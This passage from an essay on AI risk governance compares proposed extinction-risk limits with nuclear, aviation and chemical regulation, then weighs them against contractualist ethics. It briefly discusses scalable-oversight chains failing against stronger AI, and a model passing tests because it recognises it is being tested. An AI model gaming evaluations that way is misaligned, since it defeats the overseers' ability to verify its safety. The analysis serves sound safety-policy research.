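Russell's extension of the reactor limit to extinction is harder to defend. He makes the limit ten to 100 times stricter without giving a rule for choosing the factor. If a large release killed 8,000 people and the limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, as it does on the British line, the limit for extinction would be a million times stricter than the one for reactors, or one in ten trillion a year. The asteroid comparison gives him a firmer basis for one in 100 million, but Kent's objection to the asteroid test, that an unavoidable natural danger does not justify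 adding an avoidable one, applies here too.

Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year gives one person a risk of seven in ten million over 70 years, just under the FDA's one in a million. The FDA considered risks below its figure too small to be a concern, whereas Russell would not allow anyone to build a system that exceeds his limit.

His factor of ten million in Munich comes from dividing a 10% risk, which some company heads acknowledge, by one in 100 million a year. The 10% must also be converted to an annual risk for the two to be comparable. If it covers a decade, the annual risk is about 1.05% and the factor is about one million. If it covers the years to 2100, the annual risk is 0.14% and the factor is 140,000. The range he gave in the interview, 100,000 to a million, is therefore more defensible than the Munich figure.

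The table applies Russell's limit of one in 100 million to estimates from the previous section. The last column uses a limit ten times stricter than the NRC's actual benchmark for core damage, which is the smallest tightening Russell uses.

| Estimate | Annual risk | Multiple of 1 in 100 million | Multiple of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, over 10% in ten years | Over 1 in 100 | Over 1,000,000 | Over 1,000 |
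| Researchers' median, 5% in 100 years | 5.1 in 10,000 | 51,000 | 51 |
| Tournament's AI experts, 3% by 2100 | 3.9 in 10,000 | 39,000 | 39 |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 4.9 in 100,000 | 4,900 | 5 |
| A sceptic's 0.01% by 2100 | 1.3 in a million | 130 | 0.13 |

Correcting the nuclear premise makes every multiple 1,000 times smaller, but only the sceptic's estimate then meets the limit.

Russell does not rely on these estimates being right. In his testimony he said he didn't know where the widely quoted figures came from, and that the risk is very hard to measure, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. In Munich he wanted developers to show, before releasing a product, that the risk of losing control is below a defined limit. Under that rule, a developer could not defend itself by pointing out that the estimates are guesses.

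In February 2026 he also said in an interview that governments were letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). One bullet in six chambers is a 17% risk. The interview attributes estimates of 10% to Google's Sundar Pichai, 20% to Musk and 25% to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, although these are for catastrophic harm, not extinction.

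### One in a billion per flight-hour

American regulators set a limit for aviation that looks stricter. Koessler and colleagues report that the probability of a failure that prevents "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The limit applies separately to each way an aircraft's systems might fail. Regulators based it on the rate of serious accidents, which was about one per million flight-hours. Faulty systems caused roughly a tenth of those accidents, or one per ten million flight-hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so they divided this lower rate by 100 to set the limit for each.

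A passenger who flies ten hours a year would therefore face a risk of about one in a million a year from all 100 failures together, which is the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable. A pilot who flies 900 hours a year would face about nine in 100,000.

If exposure to AI were continuous, a limit of one in a billion per hour would allow about a one-in-114,000 chance of extinction each year, nearly 900 times looser than Russell's limit. The superforecasters' estimate would be about six times this yearly limit, and the tournament's AI experts' estimate about 44 times. Applying an "aviation safety" standard to AI therefore requires specifying how much AI counts as an hour of flight.

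Test flights alone could not confirm that an aircraft meets the standard. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Engineers instead study how each part fails, add backups and calculate the chance that everything fails together.

An AI developer could run a million copies of a model at once and collect three billion hours of testing in about four months. Those hours would be good evidence only if the tests resembled real use. A model that behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested could pass any number of tests. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) also hold in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is not enough.

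### The Australian survey

In the 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, 94% of 933 Australians wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel (2026) presents the results alongside expert forecasts in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*. He writes that expert assessments put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher than aviation's, and that AI experts put it 30,000 times higher. He compares the lower ratio to five Dreamliner airliners crashing every day.

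His article sets a one-in-30-million risk of death *per flight* beside a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe *by 2100*. Dividing one by the other would be meaningless, but he also mentions that flying kills about 150 people a year. The two aviation figures agree if passengers make 4.5 billion journeys a year, so the toll must be worldwide. A calculation using the 2022 forecasting tournament comes close to both of his ratios:

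1. By the superforecasters' estimates, the expected share of people killed is at least 0.38% from extinction and 0.175% from smaller catastrophes, or 0.555% in total.
2. In a population of eight billion, that is 44 million expected deaths, or about 590,000 a year for 75 years.
3. Dividing by 150 gives about 3,900.

If AI experts put the probability of extinction at 3% and of any catastrophe at 12%, the same steps give 4.2 million deaths a year and a ratio of about 28,000. The comparison to Dreamliner crashes is also consistent, since 590,000 deaths a year equals five crashes a day with about 320 people on each plane.

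If Noetel did something like this, he compared deaths per year with deaths per year, which is legitimate. But the result describes the average human being, and many people never fly. With the superforecasters' figures, the ratio for an individual depends on how often that person does:

| Risk from flying | Risk from AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One flight | Whole period to 2100 | 170,000 |
| World average, one year | One year | 4,000 |
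| Two flights a year | One year | 1,100 |
| Twenty flights a year | One year | 110 |

The first row shows the effect of mismatched units. The last row compares the risk from AI with the risk a frequent flyer already accepts, and the gap is still large.

Survey respondents can say AI should be as safe as an aircraft without giving anything up, so the questions that offered a trade-off are more informative. Eighty per cent of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would refuse to accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

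These answers are much more cautious than current policy but much less cautious than the aviation standard. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the 0.5% risk remaining after the delay would be about the same as the personal risk behind Noetel's ratio of 4,000. If everyone who did not refuse the 1% risk would have accepted it, at least 44% of respondents wanted AI to be as safe as flying but would also have accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe for large enough benefits. The survey is good evidence that Australians want AI to be much safer, but it does not show that they have settled on a numerical limit.

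### Tegmark's calculation

In May 2025, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark told the Guardian that anyone building superintelligent AI should calculate the probability that people lose control of it. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton's reported limit on the risk of igniting the atmosphere, and his own estimate was about 90%. Tegmark said it was not enough for companies to feel good about the odds. He hoped that if several companies calculated similar figures, governments would find the will to agree on international safety rules.

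Tegmark and three MIT students had modelled part of the problem in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They treated supervision as a contest between a weaker AI system and a stronger one, and rated both on the Elo scale used for chess players. Each system could supervise a slightly stronger one, up to the system that people want to control. In their examples, this chain of supervision succeeded less than 52% of the time when the final system was 400 points stronger than the first supervisor. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent scores about ten points in 11 games.

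The wartime physicists had a great advantage over anyone attempting this calculation because they knew the physical laws that govern hot air. Nobody has comparable laws for the behaviour of an AI system, and a model based on games may omit the ways people would actually lose control. Tegmark's proposal would still require companies to publish their assumptions, which outsiders could challenge. It does not specify how high a risk society should accept.

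### Why a risk limit might only inform decisions

Koessler and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguish three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. It is easy to measure but is a poor guide to danger, so they would use it only to select models for closer examination. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as give useful instructions for making a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of the harm itself. They consider risk thresholds the best in principle but the hardest to apply, and recommend using them mainly to set capability thresholds.

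A company would first choose a limit on risk, then map the ways a model could lead to harm and work out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of succeeding. The risk of at least one success is about one in 1,000 a year. A model that doubled everyone's chances would add another one in 1,000. If the limit on added risk is one in 10,000 a year, the company could release that model only with safeguards that stop at least nine in ten of these people from using it. Without safeguards, it could release only a model that raised their chances by 10% or less.

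This method helps a company treat different risks consistently. A company that sets capability thresholds by intuition may tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing. The method also commits the company to a limit in advance. After spending heavily on a model, its managers will be tempted to accept whatever risk they find.

Koessler and colleagues nevertheless say that risk limits should inform decisions but not determine them, mainly because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. This is partly because companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. A strict limit also gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates, which is easy when every input is a matter of judgement. To make this harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps, such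 as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no assessor controls the final figure.

Under this scheme, a company that exceeds the limit might have to run further tests or inform its board or a regulator, who could have a veto. But the company could leave a capability threshold unchanged because it distrusts the risk estimate or values the model's benefits. This discretion is sensible if estimates can be wrong in either direction, but a company that wants to proceed could use either reason as an excuse.

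How strict the limit should be is a separate problem. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries, and those limits vary enormously. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable frequency ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year.

Russell has also asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence", according to NDTV. An estimate that defines harm broadly can be impossible to compare with such limits. The June 2026 study of 272 experts by Noetel and others defined a catastrophe as harm on the scale of a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. The experts put the probability of a catastrophe within five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of risk. A regulator could not compare these estimates with a limit on deaths, because some of the catastrophes might kill nobody.

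### Marginal risk

Many dangers, such as cyberattacks, existed before AI. For these, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds. They want it stated in absolute terms, because the same percentage rise means many more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks.

The difficulty is choosing the baseline. A company could compare its new model with a world without AI, with its own previous model or with whatever its competitors have released. If competitors' models count as part of the baseline, every company can use the others' recklessness to excuse its own. Suppose each new model is allowed to add one in 10,000 to the annual risk that already exists when it is released. After 100 releases, the annual risk could be one percentage point higher even if every company had obeyed the limit.

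Koessler and colleagues would apply a limit to the total risk of losing control of an AI system, because this is a new danger with no baseline from before AI. The extinction estimates are also of total risk. A company that argues it should build a dangerous system because a rival otherwise will is counting only the risk it would add, not the total, and all of its rivals can make the same argument.

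Researchers have still not settled these questions. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find unresolved problems at every stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, including how to set risk criteria and how to decide what risk is acceptable. They note that most existing standards were written for AI systems with a single narrow purpose, and that some safety practices emerging at AI companies may undermine established methods. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) surveyed attempts to model AI risk and found that the work was fragmented and the quantitative studies were only partial.

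### What companies and governments use in late 2026

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". The commitment let them define the thresholds by capability instead of probability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in the frameworks that Koessler and colleagues examined that year. Those frameworks mostly covered whether a capability could cause great harm, not how likely the harm was.

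Anthropic has since published an overall judgement of risk, but in words rather than as a number. It said that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) was low as of July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the claim in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of safeguards or training. But it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

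A risk described only as "low" cannot be compared with a regulatory limit. A regulator of chemical plants might use the word for a chance of one in a million, while some people in the debate about AI would use it for 1%. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries very rarely define their thresholds in words alone.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold determines which companies have extra duties, but it does not limit how much danger they may create. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025 to help with compliance, has companies define their own tiers of risk, chiefly by capability, and justify which tiers they accept. It does not set a maximum probability of harm.

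*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has publicly decided on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, and argues that governments should set them openly instead of leaving them to engineers or companies. Behrens and Özcan found that in the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries, governments usually define the acceptable risk and companies must prove that they meet it. For AI, they found mostly voluntary commitments.

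The newest American arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is also voluntary. Companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. None of the reported terms sets a maximum probability of catastrophe for the auditors to check the companies against. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

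## Do the regulatory limits express a contractualist principle?

People who propose a numerical limit for AI usually borrow it from another industry, and whether that makes sense depends on why the industry has the limit. If regulators cap the risk to one person because each person can object to the risk they bear, the cap clearly applies to AI. It may not apply if they chose it because their staff had too many chemicals to examine, or because a stricter cap would have closed too many factories.

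### Six limits side by side

| Limit | Person protected | Lower line | Upper line | Does the number of people count? | Does cost count? | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, animal drugs in food | Heavy consumer | 1 in a million per lifetime | The same figure | No | Only when the FDA chose the figure | No significant increase in cancer |
| EPA, air pollutants | Most exposed neighbour | 1 in a million per lifetime | About 1 in 10,000 per lifetime | Yes | Only below the upper line | Safety, then an ample margin |
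| OSHA, carcinogens at work | Worker exposed for 45 years | About 1 in 1,000 over those years | None | It may | Yes, through feasibility | Reducing significant risks |
| NRC, prompt deaths from reactor accidents | Average neighbour within a mile | 5 in 10 million per year | None | No | Yes, once protection is adequate | No significant addition to ordinary risks |
| HSE, risks to the public | Hypothetical person in a fixed place | 1 in a million per year | 1 in 10,000 per year | Only for large accidents | Mainly below the upper line | Equity above the upper line, mainly utility below it |
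| Dutch location risk | Someone who never leaves the spot | None | 1 in a million per year | Only in separate policies on group risk | No | Protecting homes and other vulnerable buildings |

The case for a contractualist reading starts with whom the regulators protect. All of them except the NRC protect someone with high exposure, which an agency that only wanted to minimise deaths would have little reason to do. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, a paper from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives an example. Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. Someone can remove Amy's risk or the risk to all the others, but not both. Helping the 200 saves two lives on average, while helping Amy saves half a life. Ex ante contractualism still favours Amy, because her complaint is 50 times as strong as anyone else's. A regulator makes the same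 choice when it starts with the household closest to a factory.

Philosophers call this conflict between helping the greatest number and helping those most at risk the prevention paradox, after Geoffrey Rose. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) argues that ex ante contractualism matches most people's intuitions in many such cases, though perhaps not all.

The upper limits also fit a contractualist ban on adding up small gains to different people. HSE would normally refuse a risk above its limit however many people stood to gain, and the EPA must decide what risk is acceptable before it may consider costs. HSE also appeals to equity, which is the kind of reason a contractualist would give.

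But OSHA and the NRC set no upper line, so the contractualist reading fits at best some of the limits, and mostly their upper lines.

### What 132 decisions reveal

Published limits are only part of regulatory practice. Travis and colleagues' review of 132 American decisions shows what agencies did in individual cases. It uses the officials' risk estimates without correcting them, because these were the estimates the officials had when they made their decisions.

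Agencies' decisions about public exposure consistently followed maximum individual risk only at the extremes. They regulated every chemical with a lifetime risk above about four in 1,000, and acted only once on a risk below one in a million, in a decision by the FDA. In between, they regulated some chemicals and not others, and the number of people exposed did not explain the difference. Travis and colleagues knew that number for 58 decisions, where it ranged from 9,700 to 230 million, and found no strong link between it and the likelihood of regulation.

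Only a plot of individual risk against the expected number of cancer deaths showed the two thresholds falling. As expected deaths approached 250, a number that only a hazard to the whole country could cause, the upper threshold fell from about four in 1,000 to three in 10,000, and the lower one from one in 10,000 to one in a million.

The finding that cost decided the cases in between rests on only 23 chemicals. But the cut-off of about $2 million per life saved was close to the $1.5 million in the EPA's guidance at the time.

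The evidence has some weaknesses. For small groups at high risk, Travis and colleagues had to use 19 workplace decisions, assuming that the public deserves at least as much protection as workers. For almost a third of the population estimates, officials had multiplied the highest individual risk by the number of people, which exaggerates the toll. Only six of the decisions in the final chart came before 1980, so the chart mostly shows decisions made under the Reagan administration.

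The lower level also changed during those six years of decisions. Before 1980, agencies generally agreed on one in a million, whatever the size of the population. The decisions that tolerated higher risks for small groups all came after 1983. If one in a million had been the risk at which a person can reasonably object, it is hard to see why that threshold should have risen a hundredfold within a few years for people in small groups.

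### Why a limit that tightens suggests aggregation

Suppose someone faces a lifetime risk of one in 100,000 from a nearby plant. Based on the pattern, we would expect an agency to leave the risk alone if only a few neighbours share it, but it may well act if the whole country does. The person has the same prospects in both cases, and therefore the same complaint. The total number of deaths differs, but contractualism does not allow anyone to appeal to that total.

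When officials declined to regulate a risk in the lowest region, they nearly always cited the small number of cancers it would cause. Travis and colleagues found only two exceptions, arsenic from zinc smelters and benzene from storage vessels. Both sources already had the best available controls, and stricter ones could have closed the industry.

A contractualist could make a good case for a different explanation, though the officials did not make it themselves. Everyone in the country faces every nationwide hazard at once, but hardly anyone lives near more than a few dangerous plants. Holding each person's total risk to the same level might therefore require a stricter limit on each nationwide hazard.

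The pattern also doesn't fit a rule based only on the total number of expected deaths. Suppose an agency ignores a risk of one in 10,000 when 10,000 people bear it, which means one expected death. To allow the same toll among 230 million people, it would have to lower that threshold to about four in a billion. The agencies stopped at one in a million, about 230 times higher. They gave the total some weight, but much less than such a rule would require.

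Travis and colleagues called the consistency among agencies surprising. Eight years later, Sadowitz and Graham concluded nearly the opposite, that American policy on cancer risk did not follow "any coherent or uniform process". They found that figures anywhere from one in 100 to one in 100 million mattered in some programme. The two findings are compatible because there was a wide gap between the risk above which agencies always acted and the risk below which they never did. Within that gap, one agency could permit a risk 40 times as high as another did for a hazard to a small group, and 300 times as high for a nationwide hazard.

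### Adler's criticism of individual risk

Matthew Adler, a law professor, thinks that regulators should give less weight to individual risk. In *Against "Individual Risk"* (2005), he compares three hazards that each impose a one-in-a-million risk of death on everyone exposed. A waste dump affects 10,000 people, a workplace chemical affects a million, and a contaminant in drinking water affects 100 million. A test of individual risk treats all three alike, but the expected numbers of deaths are 0.01, one and 100. The water will almost certainly kill someone, while the dump will almost certainly kill nobody.

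Contractualists can partly accommodate this. Under the ex post version, the strength of the worst-off person's complaint depends on the chance that at least one person dies, which is 1% for the dump, 63% for the workplace chemical and practically 100% for the water. That would justify a stricter rule for the water than for the dump. But it would not justify a stricter rule for 100 million people than for ten million, because one death is already practically certain at ten million and each further death is a different person's complaint. Scanlon lets the number of people break ties between equally strong complaints, but there is no tie here because a slightly higher water bill is a weaker complaint than death.

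Adler's other objection is that regulators use frequencies, such as the share of people with a certain exposure who would develop cancer. Adler would have them use degrees of belief instead, which can also account for doubts about whether the scientific model is right. AI extinction estimates are already degrees of belief, so on Adler's view they are the right kind of number for a regulator, though that doesn't make them reliable.

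He also points out that agencies do not use individual risk consistently. OSHA has judged workplace carcinogens by the risk to one worker, but it traditionally judged hazards that cause injuries by the total number of deaths or lost working days. A worker who dies in a fall has as strong a complaint as one who dies of leukaemia, so contractualism gives no reason for the difference.

Risks below a threshold can also add up. Four thousand hazards at one in a million each would give a person a risk of four in 1,000, the level above which agencies always acted in the 132 decisions. Justice Stevens counted thousands of known or suspected carcinogens in American workplaces, so four thousand is not absurd. Adler (2007) similarly argues in *Why De Minimis?* that leaving unlikely outcomes out of a calculation can badly distort the answer if their combined probability is substantial.

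Contractualism tests principles instead of single acts, so it accounts for how small risks add up. A principle that let anyone impose a one-in-a-million risk on anyone else would expose each person to every such risk that others chose to impose, and that person's complaint should reflect the total. American regulators usually look at one drug or one category of plant at a time, so their practice protects individuals from accumulated risk less than contractualism would.

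### Other explanations of the limits

Perhaps agencies just want to save effort. In *Why De Minimis?*, Adler concludes that this is the only promising defence of a lower line. He asks whether a perfectly rational and conscientious official would ever need one. If the official's aim is to maximise expected welfare, the value of a policy is

value = *p* × (expected welfare if the harm occurs) + (1 − *p*) × (expected welfare if it does not)

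where *p* is the probability of the harm. As *p* falls, the first part of the sum counts for less and less, but at no point does it drop out. An official with unlimited time would therefore have no use for a cut-off.

Officials have limited time, and a quick test that dismisses the smallest risks lets them concentrate on the others. Yet Adler does not think anyone knows how to choose the cut-off. A limit of one in ten would save more effort than one in a million, but it would obviously be too high. An agency could find out whether a shortcut loses too much only by doing the full calculation that the shortcut was supposed to avoid. This explanation fits the history of the lower line well, but it doesn't explain why a regulator would ever refuse a risk regardless of cost.

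It also gives no reason to ignore a small chance of extinction. When an agency neglects a one-in-a-million risk to 10,000 people, the expected loss is 0.01 deaths. For a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, it is 8,000 deaths, which would justify a good deal of an official's time.

A second possibility is that agencies try to maximise welfare. In the United States this has been official policy since 1981, when President Reagan ordered agencies to choose regulatory objectives "to maximize the net benefits to society". *Nonconsequentialist Precaution* (Morgan-Knapp, 2015) reports that Presidents Clinton and Obama reaffirmed the approach. The order explains why cost per life saved influenced the decisions that Travis and colleagues studied, most of which came after it. It doesn't explain why cost stopped mattering once a risk was high enough, or why the EPA leaves cost out of its first step.

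The third alternative is that people have a right not to have others impose risks on them. Regulators seem to treat imposed risks more strictly than natural ones. According to Sadowitz and Graham, the EPA recommends that householders act against radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, when it poses a lifetime cancer risk of about one in 100. That is 100 times the risk the EPA presumes acceptable from a factory. American engineers have designed many levees to hold back only the "100-year flood", which has a 1% chance of being exceeded each year. Over 70 years, a town behind such a levee has about an even chance of seeing a larger flood.

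But a right against risk does not produce a threshold either. Adler imagines someone who, for thrills, plays Russian roulette with another person using a bomb with a one-in-ten-million chance of exploding. The risk is a tenth of the FDA's figure, but imposing it is still wrong. The philosopher David McCarthy, who defends such a right, holds that every risk of death infringes it, however small, and that large enough benefits can justify the infringement.

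Adler gives an example of how this view might apply to pollution. A factory process kills ten people a year, imposes individual risks of up to one in 10,000, and saves $70 million compared with a cleaner process. If a life is worth $6 million, the harm comes to $60 million. The savings are only slightly larger, and anyone who believes in a right against risk will want them to be several times larger, so the process is wrong. If the risks fall a hundredfold and the savings stay the same, the savings are 117 times the harm and the process may be permissible. If the savings also fall a hundredfold, the process is wrong again, even though nobody's risk is now above one in a million, because the verdict depends on the ratio of benefit to harm.

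None of these explanations covers all of regulatory practice. Saving effort best explains the lower lines, and maximising welfare best explains decisions about risks between the lower and upper lines. Contractualism and rights explain the upper lines better, where there are upper lines.

### Whether contractualism gives a threshold

*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (James 2012) describes a dilemma for contractualists who write about risk. If people may object to a policy based on what actually happens to them, contractualism rules out most public policies, because nearly every policy harms somebody. If they may object based only on their prospects, it is unclear how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

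Morgan-Knapp illustrates both sides with a factory whose pollution gives each of a million people a one-in-500,000 chance of fatal cancer. About two of them will die, and either victim could object to dying for other people's benefit. But the same objection would forbid driving to a café, since any journey might kill someone. If complaints are judged by people's prospects instead, nobody has one as long as the factory's expected benefit to each person outweighs the risk. Contractualism then agrees with cost-benefit analysis. The two differ when some people expect to lose overall. Morgan-Knapp's rule protects those people by requiring regulators to allow risky activities only in forms "whose expected value is not negative for anyone".

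This rule sets no numerical limit on risk. A risk of one in a million breaks it if the person bearing the risk gets nothing in return, and a much larger risk may satisfy it. Ex ante complaints in general have no numerical threshold either. Their strength rises smoothly with probability, and whether a complaint succeeds depends on the strongest complaint on the other side.

That comparison does not always favour the person at risk. Suppose again that a life is worth 10. In 1989 the EPA estimated the risk to the person nearest a coke plant at seven in 1,000. If the cancer would be fatal, that person has a complaint of 0.07. Now suppose that one employee would lose a job if the plant closed, a loss of 0.1. The employee has the stronger complaint, so a contractualist might have to leave the plant open. A contractualist can consider a large loss to one person, but cannot add up many small losses.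 The EPA's health-only decision excludes both, so even the American rule that looks most contractualist does not quite match contractualism.

A contractualist could justify a threshold as a rule for busy officials. A person with a risk of one in 10,000 has a complaint 100 times as strong as that of a person with a risk of one in a million. If an agency has time to examine only one hazard, the second person could not reasonably reject a rule that tells it to examine the hazard facing the first. Adler leaves this kind of argument open. The threshold it supports would depend on how many officials the agency employs, so it would not apply to an agency with a different workload.

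Contractualists also disagree about whose prospects to consider. Johann Frick defends mass vaccination on ex ante grounds, because it improves each person's prospects beforehand, even though it is almost certain to harm a few. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why anyone owes compensation to the victims of everyday risky practices, since the practices were justifiable to them beforehand.

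Steuwer thinks that Frick describes some victims' prospects wrongly. In one of his examples, a government can avert a disaster in two ways. In the first, a man named Bob Johnson would lose his leg. The second would release dust over California that is harmless to everybody except one unknown resident, whose genes make it fatal. If nobody can feasibly identify the resident, Frick would count 40 million tiny complaints against releasing the dust. Steuwer objects that the dust would be certain to kill this particular person, who therefore has a full-strength complaint against death, whether or not anyone knows his or her name. If a giant roulette wheel chose the victim instead, nobody's death would be certain in advance, and Steuwer would agree that each Californian has only a tiny complaint.

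When a regulator limits cancer risk to one in a million, that figure is an average over people who differ in their susceptibility. The average may be fairly close to each person's own risk if the disease depends partly on chance. But if the disease depends entirely on genes, a few people are certain to become ill and the rest face no risk, so on Steuwer's view the regulator's figure is not the risk that any of them faces.

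### Weak complaints about catastrophes

Contractualism can give little support to preventing catastrophes. Curran asks whether to give 100 million people a pill that removes a 0.005% risk of a fatal disease, or to cure one man, Arthur, who will almost certainly die without treatment. The pill would save 5,000 people on average. On the ex ante view, Arthur should be treated, because his complaint is about 20,000 times as strong as anyone else's. On the ex post view, the pill should be chosen if the risks are independent, because thousands of people will die without it. But if the 100 million would all die together or all survive, Arthur should be treated on the ex post view too, because each complaint against death is then weighted by only 0.005%.

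Curran admits this is hard to accept in some cases. She describes a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing all ten million people in a city, and an engineering project that could protect them. By the same reasoning, a government should save one sick man instead. Most people would think a government that did so was irresponsible.

One of Curran's replies is to judge whole programmes of protection. A single project with a 0.05% chance of preventing a disaster will probably save nobody. A government that undertook 1,000 independent projects of this kind would have a 39% chance of preventing at least one disaster, and with 6,000 it would have a 95% chance. At that point somebody has a nearly full-strength complaint against abandoning the programme. Curran sees a problem with this reply, because a useless project could be justified as part of the programme. She also doubts that it works for efforts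 to protect the distant future, which change the odds so little that nobody could carry out enough of them.

The volcano case involves a low probability of an eruption, whereas Curran's argument about the distant future depends on how little anyone can change the probability of an outcome. People's complaints against failing to fund the prevention of a very likely catastrophe would still be weak if the money would hardly change its likelihood.

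Rethink Priorities reaches a similar conclusion about charity. It compares donations that prevent deaths from malaria, through groups such as the Against Malaria Foundation, with donations that slightly reduce the risk of extinction. The argument has three steps:

1. Contractualism favours preventing a grave harm to a few people over preventing tiny harms to any number of others.
2. On the ex ante view, the same holds for probabilities, as in Amy's case. A large cut in one person's risk of death outweighs tiny cuts in many people's risks.
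3. A donation for bed nets cuts some people's risk of death by much more than a donation against extinction cuts anyone's.

Rethink Priorities concedes that AI could be an exception to the third step. Contractualism favours donating to prevent extinction if extinction is likely enough within the lifetimes of people now living and a donor can reduce that probability by enough. Rethink Priorities doubts that most people's views would meet these conditions.

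### Imposing a risk instead of failing to reduce it

Both arguments concern what donors or rescuers owe to others, whereas regulatory limits apply to people who create a danger. Even when the hazard is the same, the probability of harm that a developer adds can be much larger than the probability that a donor removes. The table assumes a 5% chance of extinction from AI, to which ten developers contribute equally. It also uses Rethink Priorities' assumption that a donor could reduce that chance by one ten-thousandth of its size. Life is again worth 10.

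| Choice | Effect on one person's risk of death | Strength of that person's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| A donor declines to fund research on safety | 5 in a million | 0.00005 |
| One developer goes ahead | 5 in 1,000 | 0.05 |
| A government allows all ten to go ahead | 5 in 100 | 0.5 |

The complaint against the donor is much weaker than a complaint about the nausea in Curran's earlier example, but the complaint against the government is 10,000 times as strong as the one against the donor. Someone can therefore agree with Curran and Rethink Priorities about charity and still think that the developers are acting wrongly under contractualism.

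Rethink Priorities also says that causing harm seems, if anything, harder to justify to people than failing to prevent it. Many contractualists would agree, so a developer would need a better justification than a donor even if both made the same difference to everyone's risk.

The contractualist test is whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that allows all ten developers to go ahead. Each person faces the full 5% under that principle, even though a developer might argue that its own decision makes almost no difference because a rival would build the same system anyway. The comparison should also include what a person would lose if nobody went ahead, so the figure of 0.5 is not enough by itself to show whether someone could reasonably reject the principle.

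Contractualism doesn't support an especially strict limit on extinction risk. Steuwer describes a gas that has a one-in-40-million chance of killing all 40 million Californians and otherwise harms nobody. Because each resident has only a tiny complaint, Steuwer concludes that a contractualist should accept the gas if the alternative is that one person loses a leg. By the same reasoning, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction gives each person no stronger complaint than a one-in-a-million risk that only they will die. Stuart Russell's view that the limit for extinction should be far below the limit for a reactor accident therefore needs some other basis, such as the number of deaths or the loss of future generations.

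### From what regulators do to what they should do

Travis and colleagues proposed the pattern in the 132 decisions as guidelines, arguing that agencies that adopted them would remain consistent with their past decisions. But past practice is worth continuing only if there were good reasons for it, or if people now rely on it. Sadowitz and Graham thought that American practice reflected "the strength of particular personalities" and bureaucratic factors at least as much as legislation, and the FDA's choice of one in a million is an example.

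Some arguments for limiting AI appeal to precedent, claiming that governments already accept a principle and must apply it consistently. These arguments require the regulatory record to express the principle, but the record only partly supports contractualism. British and Dutch regulations and the EPA's air rules support a cap on the risk to one person. However, American officials regularly cited the expected number of cancers when they decided whether to act, which is evidence against a general ban on adding up harms.

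Regulatory limits can be a useful precedent even when their rationale is uncertain. An agency may ignore risks below a certain level to save effort, to increase welfare or to protect rights. On any of these explanations, an estimated 5% risk of death for everyone is too large to ignore, and a regulator who believed the estimate should examine AI and ask developers to justify the risk. Only the stronger claim, that no sum of small gains to other people could justify the risk, depends on contractualism or a similar theory of rights.

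A person can also argue directly from contractualism, without mentioning the FDA or the EPA. That argument would be unaffected if every existing limit turned out to be a historical accident. But it requires defending contractualism itself, including its apparent implication that a government should treat Donald and leave ten million people under the volcano.

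## Can benefits justify a larger risk to each person?

A developer might reply to the contractualist that each person also stands to gain from AI. An ex ante complaint depends on a person's prospects as a whole. If AI might kill someone but is more likely to cure them of a fatal disease, that person may have no complaint. Drug residues in beef and benzene in the air provide almost no benefit to the people who eat or breathe them. If AI could lengthen everyone's life or multiply everyone's income, a limit designed for residues may be the wrong standard.

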